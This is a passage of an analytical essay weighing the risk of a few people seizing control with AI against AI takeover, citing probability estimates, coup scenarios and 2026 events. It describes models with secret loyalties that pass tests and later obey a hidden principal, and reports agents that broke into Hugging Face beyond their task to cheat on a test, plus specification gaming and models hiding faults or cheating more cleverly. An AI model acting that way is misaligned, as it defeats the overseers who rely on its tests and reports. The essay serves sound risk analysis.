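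Counting the two kinds of tyranny separately also shows the value of measures that wouldn't prevent a takeover but would keep it reversible. For example, armies could keep human soldiers in essential positions, and several countries could keep enough computing power to run their own advanced AI. These measures would do little for people in the first years of a tyranny, but they could help later generations end it.

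## How AI could put a few people in control, and how likely that is

Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help. Dean Ball points out in *These Parchment Barriers* that they have also needed taxpayers. He thinks the output of data centres could replace the revenue from people's labour, just as autonomous weapons and software could replace soldiers and officials. Elections might continue, but voters would have little bargaining power.

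Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, but he writes in a personal capacity. He considers concentrated power the most serious kind of AI risk in the long run, although OpenAI is one of the few organisations that might gain it.

### Taking over a state

In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to use it to stage a coup, and that these people could do so even in an established democracy.

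In the simplest method, which needs no deception, an army replaces many of its soldiers with drones and robots designed to obey the head of state. Soldiers can refuse an order to arrest the members of parliament, but machines that check only who gave the order will carry it out. A general could do the same if the machines obeyed him, and 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds that a hostile foreign government might find a way to make them obey it.

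A secret loyalty would let someone without official authority take control. For example, the head of an AI company could have its best model trained to secretly obey them. The army might then buy that model, or use it to write the software for its drones. The drones could pass their tests and obey their commanders for years, until the executive told them to stop. Very few people would have to know about the plan, but they would have to hide the loyalty from everyone who examined the model, including others at the company.

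A group whose AI is much better at cyber attack than the army's AI is at defence could hack the army's machines to take them over, or to disable the ones that would resist, even if it had no influence over how they were made. This favours anyone with sole access to a much better model than everyone else's.

All three methods also make a plot easier to keep secret. If a coup needs 20 officers, and each has a 10% chance of giving it away (an invented figure), the chance that it stays secret is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI systems do most of the work and only three people know, that chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73%.

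Armies still consist mostly of people, so the first two methods aren't yet practical on a large scale. There is more evidence for hacking. Ball notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they went beyond their assigned tasks and built on one another's discoveries. An AI company is a much easier target than a military command network, but these agents broke in without anybody ordering an attack.

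A leader already in office may not need a coup. 80,000 Hours uses "autocratisation" to describe political leaders, elected or not, using AI to entrench themselves, for example by subduing the opposition with better surveillance and law enforcement. If a leader prosecutes one opponent this month and closes one newspaper the next, judges, officers and the public never face an obvious moment when they must decide whether to resist, as they would in a coup.

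### When governments need their citizens less

AI could also reduce citizens' power without anyone breaking the law. If AI does most jobs more cheaply than people can, wages fall and income goes to those who own the AI. The government then collects most of its taxes from a few companies, so it has a strong reason to serve their interests and less reason to protect workers, who now pay little tax.

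Suppose, again with invented figures, that taxes on workers provide 80% of a government's revenue. If half of all workers go on strike, the government loses 40% of its revenue. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and workers provide only 10%, the same strike costs the government 5%.

According to one explanation of how countries became democratic, elites gave up power when they feared revolt, or when they had less to fear from what ordinary voters wanted. Industrialisation reduced their fear of voters because the rich no longer depended so heavily on land worked by poor farmers. AI could weaken both reasons for giving up power. Machine security forces would make revolts less frightening to elites, and people living on state payments would want much higher taxes on AI companies than the owners would like.

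Oil states give some idea of what might follow, since many remain autocracies funded by oil revenue. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that a country with strong institutions can keep them even when much of its government's revenue doesn't come from its citizens. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to do nearly everything, and a government with advanced AI might not need its citizens' work.

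In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which American elections continue and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. People don't object because they are getting rich. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people hear and believe. This differs from ordinary lobbying because voters who tried to take back control would find that the oligarchs no longer needed them for anything.

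Voters could prevent this by taxing AI companies or spreading their ownership while votes still carry weight. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a LessWrong post, argues that they will act too late. It says that public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can't keep up if AI displaces workers at a realistic speed, and that in a simulation the time to intervene runs out around 2027. That date depends heavily on how quickly the simulation assumes people will lose their jobs, and the author expects some of the post to be wrong. The general worry is more convincing than the date, because legislatures are slow and would still be debating while the companies grew richer.

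Income is still far less concentrated than the supplies that AI depends on. 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company earns even 1% of it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI.

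These figures mean that if AI comes to produce most of the world's income, a lot of it will pass through very few companies unless something changes. They don't show that the owners of those companies are about to rule anyone. But this concentration would help a would-be autocrat in government, who would have to take over or intimidate only three cloud companies.

### Losing the ability to see and organise

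People can resist a grab for power only if they notice it and can act together. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar treats damage to these abilities as a separate route to concentrated control, alongside seizing power and gaining enormous wealth. In all three routes, Hadshar explains, automation lets small groups get a great deal done with large AI workforces.

In an interview that Qureshi summarises, Hadshar says that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speeds, and may not work at the speed of AI. Suppose a court takes six months to hear a challenge to a government programme whose AI workforce works 50 times as fast as people. By the time the court rules, the AI workforce will have done work that would have taken people 25 years. The court can still declare the programme illegal, but there may be no practical way to undo it.

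AI could also make it harder for people to find out what is going on. If most people ask an AI system about the news, whoever controls the system can leave things out or change the emphasis, and few users will be able to tell. People who know what is happening still need to learn that others share their anger before they'll risk protesting, and they need to meet or talk without the organisers being arrested first.

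Governments are already using software to combine information about people on a large scale. Modern Diplomacy's *Automating Oppression* (2025) describes how the US immigration agency ICE uses Palantir software to cross-reference driving records, employment information, utility bills and social media activity. Agents can build detailed profiles of individuals and their communities, which has helped them carry out raids and deportations. People provided most of this information for ordinary reasons, such as getting electricity.

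Officers still have to read the profiles and make the arrests, and courts can still hear complaints, so this is far from Hadshar's scenario. Caplan also doubted that better surveillance would matter much, since the Soviet Union after Stalin frightened people without it. But the Soviet Union needed many informers and secret policemen, and AI could let a ruler watch a population with far fewer. Once such a system exists, a new leader can use it against journalists or opposition politicians without building anything.

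The same technology could help the public. Journalists could use AI to search through government contracts, and 80,000 Hours accepts that AI could probably improve governance in many ways. Whether AI helps governments or the public more depends largely on who has the better systems and data, and governments usually have more data.

This route probably wouldn't put anyone in control by itself, because confusing the public doesn't give power to any particular person. But it makes the other routes easier. Oligarchs can pay to have information slanted in their favour, and an elected leader who controls what people hear can dismantle the courts with less opposition.

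### Disempowerment without a ruler

In all these routes somebody ends up in charge, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of civilisation even if nobody tried to take it. David Krueger, a co-author, campaigns to get rid of advanced AI chips.

"Gradual Disempowerment" gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well. People control these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems can't function without people. A company needs customers who can pay and workers who turn up, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to keep people fairly healthy and content whether or not their leaders care. Replacing people with AI weakens deliberate control and ends the systems' dependence on people.

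In a hypothetical case, a newspaper, a bank and a ministry each use AI that does exactly what their managers ask. The newspaper's goal is attention, the bank's is profit and the ministry's is economic growth. Each replaces its staff because its competitors are doing so, and a manager who refuses will lose customers or the job. The AI systems then pursue these goals more effectively than the staff did, even when doing so harms people. This harm occurs even though alignment in the usual sense has succeeded.

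Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might notice they were losing influence and still fail to stop it, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. A government could pass laws to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion. If they succeeded, they would automate more and have even more money to spend on influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an irreversible loss of human influence, and therefore in an existential catastrophe.

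The pressure to automate is well explained, but it is less clear why nobody could relieve it. People would still have votes and property in the early years, and countries have sometimes agreed to limit competition that harmed them all. Agreement would be hardest between hostile states, because each would fear that the other was secretly automating its army.

Competition stops any one group from taking over, but it also forces everyone to hand more decisions to AI. A ruler without rivals would not face this pressure and might choose to leave those decisions to people. Preventing a tyranny may therefore not be enough, since evenly matched competitors could leave ordinary people with just as little influence.

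Gradual disempowerment is also hard to classify as either of the two outcomes. It could leave a few owners with all the power, which would be concentrated control. It could also leave AI running the world without having seized power, if the owners approved whatever their systems recommended because anyone who overruled the systems fell behind.

### What stands in the way

Anyone who wants to control the future has to overcome rivals, including other countries, and this is easier with a bigger lead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the leading AI project would be stronger relative to the rest of the world if AI improved very fast, if the rapid progress lasted a long time, or if the project could keep going without outside help. Forethought can't rule out that all three will happen.

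Every AI project today depends on outside help. A developer that uses NVIDIA chips, made by TSMC and housed by a cloud company, can't easily operate without these three companies. The concentration of chipmaking is dangerous in some ways, but it also lets several companies in more than one country stop a developer from growing. This protection would fail if AI could make itself much more capable through better software alone, using the chips it already had.

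The spread of AI capabilities is another obstacle, because a usurper's AI is less useful if everyone else has something nearly as good. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every four months. The best closed models are then twice as capable as the best open ones, which probably isn't a big enough lead for a coup. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same lag makes the closed models sixteen times as capable. A short lag is therefore reassuring only while progress is fairly slow. The estimate also covers only released models, and a plotter inside a company might have a better one that nobody else has seen.

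Wide access to AI doesn't spread its profits. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* gives the example of a developer that lets everyone use its systems and still captures nearly all the economic benefit. Wide access would make a coup harder but do little to stop a few people from gaining control through economic power.

Existing law forbids most of what a usurper would need to do. A company can't keep a private army, and a president can't arrest legislators for voting the wrong way. Ball takes his title from James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers" could hold back people who wanted power. Madison and the other American founders relied on setting ambitious people against one another, so that somebody with power would have a reason to enforce the rules. This works quite well against a company, because the government is much stronger and its leaders don't want to be replaced.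 It works less well against the head of that government, who commands many of the people who enforce the law. Courts that rule against a president depend on other people to carry out the ruling.

A plotter also has to trust the AI. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face give him good reason to hesitate, since an AI that ignores the limits of its task might also ignore the person it is supposed to put in power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* joked that a successful coup of this kind would be good news about alignment, because systems able to take over a country would have handed it to the person who asked. But distrust only deters people who notice the danger and have something to lose. A leader who expects to go to prison after the next election might accept a large risk that the AI will turn on him. This obstacle will also shrink as alignment improves.

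### An estimate of about 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a LessWrong post dated 26 November 2026 and linked to Forethought's newsletter, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The figure is the pseudonymous author's own, not an official Forethought estimate.

The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The second assumption rules out AI takeover and removes a plotter's reason to distrust the AI. The 23% therefore corresponds to *q* in the simple model of expected loss, the chance that a few people use obedient systems to take control.

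Someone who isn't sure of the two assumptions has to multiply. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and alignment then has a 50% chance of success (both invented), the chance that both happen and a few people take control is:

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.23 ≈ 9%

This leaves out people who seize power with AI that is only partly aligned, so the full figure would be somewhat higher.

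The limit of 25 people covers a dictator with a small inner circle, and it would cover the executives in the story of Apex AI if their power extended to the whole world. It doesn't cover a ruling party with thousands of members, several hundred rich shareholders, or institutions that no one controls any more. The chance of concentrated control in the broader sense should therefore be higher than 23% on the same assumptions. The definition also requires control of humanity's future, so a colonel who used drones to capture a small state wouldn't count unless he went on to dominate everyone else.

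The post's table describes how each route to concentrated control would happen and what stands in its way. The two routes that contribute most to the risk are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI (A1) and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company (D2). More than half of the total risk of 23 percentage points involves a head of government.

An autocrat already controls the army, the courts and the police at home, so the main obstacle to gaining more power is other countries. AI might also correct a traditional weakness of autocracies, which is that a single ruler can't take in enough information to make good decisions. In a democracy, the head of government has legal authority and armed force but may lack the best AI, which a company with no army of its own might be able to supply. The company's systems could help the leader get around courts and elections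 that would stop either of them alone.

Routes involving the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. According to nonplus, the main reason is that a company's own government can notice a growing rival and is strong enough to stop it. With invented numbers, an autocrat who needs only to defeat foreign rivals, and has a 15% chance of doing so, is a bigger danger than an executive with a 20% chance of evading the government and then a 30% chance of defeating everyone else:

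0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

Alexander also relied on the government to restrain companies in 2015, without asking who would restrain the government. If nonplus is right, most of the danger comes from a government that no one restrains. The government may also fail to restrain companies if AI improves so fast that officials don't understand what a company has until it is too late.

The author says that the ranges around the figure are wide and that the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep someone's beliefs consistent, but it can't add new evidence. Differences in the estimates for each step also multiply. If a route needs four things to happen in turn, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the route has a 24% chance of succeeding, compared with less than 1% if each step has a 30% chance. Two sensible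 people could easily disagree that much about every step, particularly if one of them is more cautious by temperament.

The estimates also can't be checked against a historical record, because nobody has ever seized control of the world. The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the 23%, because it depends on the observable fact that heads of government already command armies and company leaders don't. Even if every figure in the post were halved or doubled, a president or party leader would still be a greater threat than an executive acting alone.

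Estimates of this kind can differ widely. The LessWrong author who expects the time for intervening to run out around 2027 gives more than a 50% chance that the current course leads by default to stable autocracy. That is a slightly different claim, because an autocracy can have more than 25 people in charge, different parts of humanity could have different rulers, and people can leave a course they don't like. Two people could therefore hold the two estimates and agree about almost everything else.

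## How likely an AI takeover is, and how the two estimates compare

The 23% estimate for concentrated control assumes that AI systems obey the people in charge of them, so it excludes AI takeover. Comparing the two dangers requires a separate estimate of how likely AI systems are to take control for themselves, and a way to express both estimates on the same basis.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Carlsmith divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

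| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
| --- | --- |
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that makes plans, understands what it would gain from power, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
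| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith was unsure about the third premise because developers might make a lot of progress by training systems against the power-seeking they can see. Fear of lawsuits or public anger would also discourage companies from releasing a system they distrusted. But a system might hide its faults, and a company under competitive pressure might release it anyway. The fifth premise doesn't follow automatically from the fourth. A trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and failures on that scale might lead to recalls, new laws or international bans.

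He also warned that this kind of calculation can mislead. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the result. An AI could also take over without all six being true, so the 5% is, if anything, too low. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Expecting powerful AI sooner can't easily explain the whole change. Even if he had become certain of the first two premises, his earlier probabilities for the other four would have given only 9.9%, so he had probably also become more worried about whether people could control such systems or correct them in time. Both estimates predate the AI agents of 2026.

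### The evidence in 2023

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found the evidence for this kind of takeover "concerning but inconclusive". The best evidence was for specification gaming, in which a system does what its instructions literally reward instead of what its designers wanted. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The agent ignored the finish line and went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points.

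Specification gaming has also done harm. One system used in healthcare predicted patients' future costs as a measure of how ill they were. Because American healthcare spent less on Black patients, the system rated them as healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. This was unfair and dangerous, but the system wasn't trying to gain anything.

There were theoretical arguments and formal proofs that AI systems might seek power, but no public example of a misaligned system doing so. In one experiment, larger language models were more likely to say that they wanted power and wanted to avoid being shut down. This was weak evidence about what they would do, since a model can say this without acting on it. In another experiment, when designers had specified the goal badly, more capable agents departed further from what the designers intended, and the change was sometimes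 sudden. A developer who had tested only the weaker agents might have missed the problem.

Hadshar interviewed six AI researchers who all worked on existential risk. None was a sceptic, yet most thought the evidence for misaligned power-seeking was at least somewhat speculative. They relied mostly on theory, partly because they thought existing systems didn't pursue goals consistently enough to seek power, even if later ones would. So the lack of examples in 2023 could reassure people about the systems of that time, but not about later ones.

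### Surveys and newer estimates

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of the participants thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years. These forecasts are about timing and speed, so they are relevant to Carlsmith's first premise but provide little evidence about the rest. They are also out of date, because many people now expect such AI within a decade.

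Longterm Wiki, a compilation of research on AI risk, gives a median expert estimate of 5% for the likelihood of an AI takeover and a mean of 14.4%, with individual answers from below 1% to 99%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of experts gave much higher estimates. Neither figure describes an opinion that most experts share, and respondents may have had different catastrophes in mind.

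Several people have given higher estimates in 2026. Basu's *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger's estimate is as high as Carlsmith's from 2022, even though it covers a narrower event and a much earlier date.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs powerful enough that people couldn't stop them from eliminating humanity will want to do so. He would say 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged. Because developers could run millions of copies of AIs no smarter than the best human researchers, he hopes these AIs will solve alignment before dangerous ones exist.

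Paul Christiano, who helped invent the use of human feedback to train AI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, is more alarmed. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures in which he says the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if people developed AI in the fastest and easiest way. He hopes the real chance is much lower because people will be more careful, but he still considers it exceptionally high.

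Christiano says nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar past events to support any such number. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by longtime critics of apocalyptic environmental claims, objects to making these estimates at all. It argues that people should examine the actual steps to a disaster instead of relying on figures that only look precise. This is good advice, though it also counts against confident low numbers. Carlsmith's premises are useful mainly because they set out the steps, so that someone who disagrees can say which one they dispute.

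### What the AI agents did in 2026

One of those steps became less speculative in 2026, when AI agents accessed outside computer systems without authorisation during tests. Burg and Jekielek (2026) report in *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* that, in the best-known case, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and at least 700 of them worked together to break into Hugging Face. Researchers later found similar breaches, and the year's incidents affected private companies, research institutions and government agencies. Other alarming reports concerned agents from Anthropic and several other developers.

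In 2021, Carlsmith called this kind of behaviour a "warning shot". He wrote that if early AI agents lie to people, break out of contained environments or gain unauthorised access to resources, this is important evidence about the methods that produced them. The Hugging Face agents fit that description because they used unauthorised access to help them cheat on a test. Their behaviour matches his argument much more closely than the example of the boat going round in circles does.

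Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But Carlsmith's argument requires only that an AI pursue an objective and gain power because it is useful, not that it have a will in any deep sense. A better reason for doubt is that these agents' aims were apparently very limited. They sought access to get a good result on one test, and nothing suggests that they planned to keep it or to stop people from correcting them later. Christiano thinks the incident otherwise resembled an attempted takeover, but he agrees that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control.

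The circumstances were also unusual because OpenAI had given the agents an impossible task and relaxed some of its normal safeguards, so the incident can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. The incidents are good evidence that developers don't reliably control what their agents do, but they are fairly weak evidence about whether an AI could take over, because breaking into one company's systems is far easier than holding power against governments that are trying to take it back.

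An invented example gives an idea of how far they should change someone's mind. Suppose a person thought there was a 20% chance that alignment would fail. They would have expected incidents like these with 90% probability if it was going to fail, and 45% if it was going to succeed. After the incidents, their estimate should be:

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.45) ≈ 33%

That is a substantial increase, but success is still twice as likely as failure. Someone who thought careless testing would produce such incidents either way should hardly change their estimate.

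A year without incidents could mean that developers had solved the problem or that their agents had become better at hiding it. Carlsmith pointed out that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect, and that more capable systems are better at predicting what people will notice. Christiano says that models already sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly.

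Warnings also help only if people act on them. The 2026 breaches led many researchers, lawmakers and industry leaders to call for limits, but President Trump played down the risks and favoured letting the industry regulate itself. Alexander uses "warning" for a more dramatic event than Carlsmith does, an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the start of the Covid pandemic. He gives a 50% chance of one before it is too late. The breaches were clearly a warning in Carlsmith's sense, but not yet in Alexander's.

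### Why speed matters

People need time to learn from a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that developers take six months to find the hidden faults in a new model. If each generation takes a year to build, they can finish checking a model before its successor is ready. If progress becomes four times as fast, a new generation arrives every three months, so two newer generations exist by the time developers find a fault, and the faulty model may have helped build both.

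AI research that speeds itself up could cause such a change. Imagine that one generation takes 12 months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before it. The total time for all future generations would be:

12 + 9 + 6.75 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months

An unlimited number of generations can't really fit into four years, so something has to stop the generations from getting shorter. If experiments and chip deliveries make each generation take at least four months, progress will settle at three generations a year. That is still fast, but people could plan for it. Carlsmith says that anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain why the feedback wouldn't fade. Rendall and colleagues add that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change the economy.

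Speed increases the danger from people as well, since it makes a short lead worth more. Which danger is greater therefore depends on how easy AI is to control as well as how fast it improves:

| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | **Concentrated control leads.** Owners and officials gain power by degrees, but courts, voters and rivals have time to resist. | **AI takeover leads, with many warnings.** People can prevent it if they stop using systems they know to be faulty, which competition makes difficult. |
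| Fast progress | **Concentrated control leads, and could be sudden.** One project or government may gain an overwhelming advantage before anyone can respond. | **AI takeover leads by a wide margin.** Developers have little time to find faults, and a person who tries to seize power with AI may lose it to the AI. |

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, fears that AI companies will lose control of systems that improve themselves. In an interview that Burg and Jekielek quote, he said that even if the companies keep control, the result would be "the most insane concentration of power" in history.

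The table leaves out how many developers are near the frontier. Carlsmith distinguishes fast progress from progress that leaves one group far ahead, because several rivals could all advance rapidly. CFG's *advanced ai possible futures* classifies scenarios by both the speed of progress and whether one actor or many dominate development. Having several evenly matched developers would make a sudden seizure of power less likely in the bottom left cell, but it would help less in the bottom right, because every developer might lose control of its AI.

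Christiano thinks people might not be able to slow down once they saw trouble, because AI companies' security is too weak to protect a superintelligence. If a company built one and delayed using it for safety reasons, someone could steal the system or learn how to build another. According to Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, there will be AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This estimate is about AI's capabilities, so his probability of an actual takeover within a year may be different.

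### Whether progress is already speeding up

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI lets it make two years of research progress in one, and it plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by then. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models hadn't reached this threshold. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) The company then invited METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, to check.

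METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

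If the threshold is a doubling due to AI alone, a simple estimate puts Anthropic short of it. The pace is now 1.9 times the old one. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without it would have been about 1.18, so AI has multiplied the pace by 1.9 / 1.18, or roughly 1.6. At the top of the index's margin of error, 2.8, the same calculation gives slightly more than 2. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has probably crossed the threshold, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is helping. He promised a separate analysis of where the company stands.

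There are good reasons to be cautious about the finding. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful AI has become in general. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these quick answers as very weak evidence.

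The pace would also have to keep rising, not just double once, to count as an explosion. METR found that people still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

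This evidence makes the bottom row of the table more likely than it seemed in August, when Anthropic's own report was the main public source. The agent incidents make the right-hand column more likely. Neither set of evidence is conclusive, but together they increase the chance of the bottom right cell, where AI takeover is the main danger.

### Comparing the two estimates

Carlsmith's 5% and the 23% don't show that concentrated control is more than four times as likely as AI takeover, because they rest on different assumptions. The 5% allows for the chance that nobody builds such powerful AI by 2070, while the 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers have solved alignment. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, another LessWrong post, also assumes that "we're lucky and the alignment problem gets solved". People who worry about takeover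 mostly have in mind cases in which alignment isn't solved.

To compare the two, it helps to assume that superintelligence arrives, and then count AI takeover where alignment fails and concentrated control where it succeeds. As an illustration, suppose alignment has a 20% chance of failing and half of all failures end in AI takeover:

AI takeover: 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%

concentrated control: 0.80 × 0.23 = 18.4%

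Concentrated control is then 1.84 times as likely as AI takeover, so AI takeover has the greater expected loss only if it would be more than 1.84 times as bad. If the chance of failure is 50%, the probability of AI takeover is 25% and that of concentrated control is 11.5%. AI takeover then has the greater expected loss if it would be more than 0.46 times as bad as concentrated control.

Other assumptions give other thresholds:

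| Chance that alignment fails | Share of failures that end in AI takeover | AI takeover | Concentrated control | AI takeover matters more if it is this many times as bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 18.4% | over 1.84 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 11.5% | over 0.46 |
| 40% | 26% | 10.4% | 13.8% | over 1.33 |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 18.4% | over 0.92 |

The third row uses Carlsmith's 2021 figures, taking the 40% from his third premise and multiplying the next two (0.65 × 0.40) to get 26%. The match is rough because his argument covers systems well short of superintelligence and his third premise is about how hard alignment is. Even so, the apparent fourfold gap almost disappears with these figures, and his higher 2022 estimate could easily make AI takeover the more likely outcome.

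The last row covers the case where no one can stop a misaligned AI once it exists, as in the situation Alexander describes. AI takeover is then slightly more likely than concentrated control, even though alignment probably succeeds.

If half of alignment failures end in takeover, the two outcomes are equally likely when alignment has about a 32% chance of failing. The 2026 incidents moved the person in the earlier example from 20% to 33%, so they would have gone from thinking that concentrated control was nearly twice as likely to thinking that AI takeover was slightly more likely. The comparison also depends on the 23%, which is mostly guesswork. In the first row of the table, halving it would lower the threshold from 1.84 to 0.92, and doubling it would raise the threshold to 3.68.

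Faster progress could make both AI takeover and concentrated control more likely, while shifting the balance towards AI takeover. Suppose it raises the chance that alignment fails from 20% to 50%, and the chance that a few people seize control if AI is obedient from 23% to 40%. The chance of AI takeover then rises to 25%, but the chance of concentrated control rises only to 20%, because AI is obedient in fewer cases.

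Alexander is one of the few people to give figures for both risks. He sees a 20% chance that humanity will be eliminated by AIs that want it gone. If that doesn't happen, he sees a 30% chance that something else will permanently limit humanity's potential, which makes 24% overall (0.80 × 0.30). But the 24% includes partly misaligned AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as regimes with abhorrent values. It also leaves out dictators who rule tolerably well, and he expects most successful coups to turn out fine. His chance of concentrated control in the broad sense could therefore be higher or lower than 24%.

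The two outcomes also overlap. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* points out that an AI takeover could leave power in a few hands or spread it among many AI systems, with no humans among them. One outcome can also turn into the other, as in a coup where the AI later overthrows the person who ordered it. The calculation counts this coup as an AI takeover because alignment failed, although a person with ordinary political ambitions started it. Better protection against coups would prevent some of these takeovers, even without progress on alignment.

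## How companies and governments present the trade-off

Unlike most people who have estimated these dangers numerically, the heads of AI companies and the US government control AI themselves. They also compare the dangers in public, usually to support something they already want to do.

### The founders' quarrel over absolute control

OpenAI began in 2015 with the hope that wide access to AI would stop anyone from dominating everyone else. Within two years, some of its founders suspected others of wanting that kind of dominance. They were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise the billions they needed, and Elon Musk wanted to run it and own most of it.

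On 20 September 2017 Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and another founder, Greg Brockman. The email became public around the time of Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever told Musk that the structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want such control, but Sutskever thought Musk's behaviour in the negotiation showed that he cared about it a great deal. Both men feared that Hassabis would create an AI dictatorship, and Sutskever argued that this was a reason not to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. He also asked Altman why the CEO title mattered so much to him. Musk broke off the talks and told the others either to leave or to keep OpenAI a non-profit.

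These messages are better evidence of what the founders believed than their public statements, because the founders didn't write them to impress the public. But the messages aren't neutral, since Sutskever and Brockman were bargaining over their own share of control.

Sutskever judged the structure by what it would let Musk do, whatever Musk said he intended. Sparrow applies the same standard in the argument about kind masters. It is also a good standard for judging the proposals company heads made in 2026.

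### Amodei on outpacing autocracies and slowing down

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) considers AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. A developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a country could be dangerous if it had aims of its own, or if it served whoever owned the data centre.

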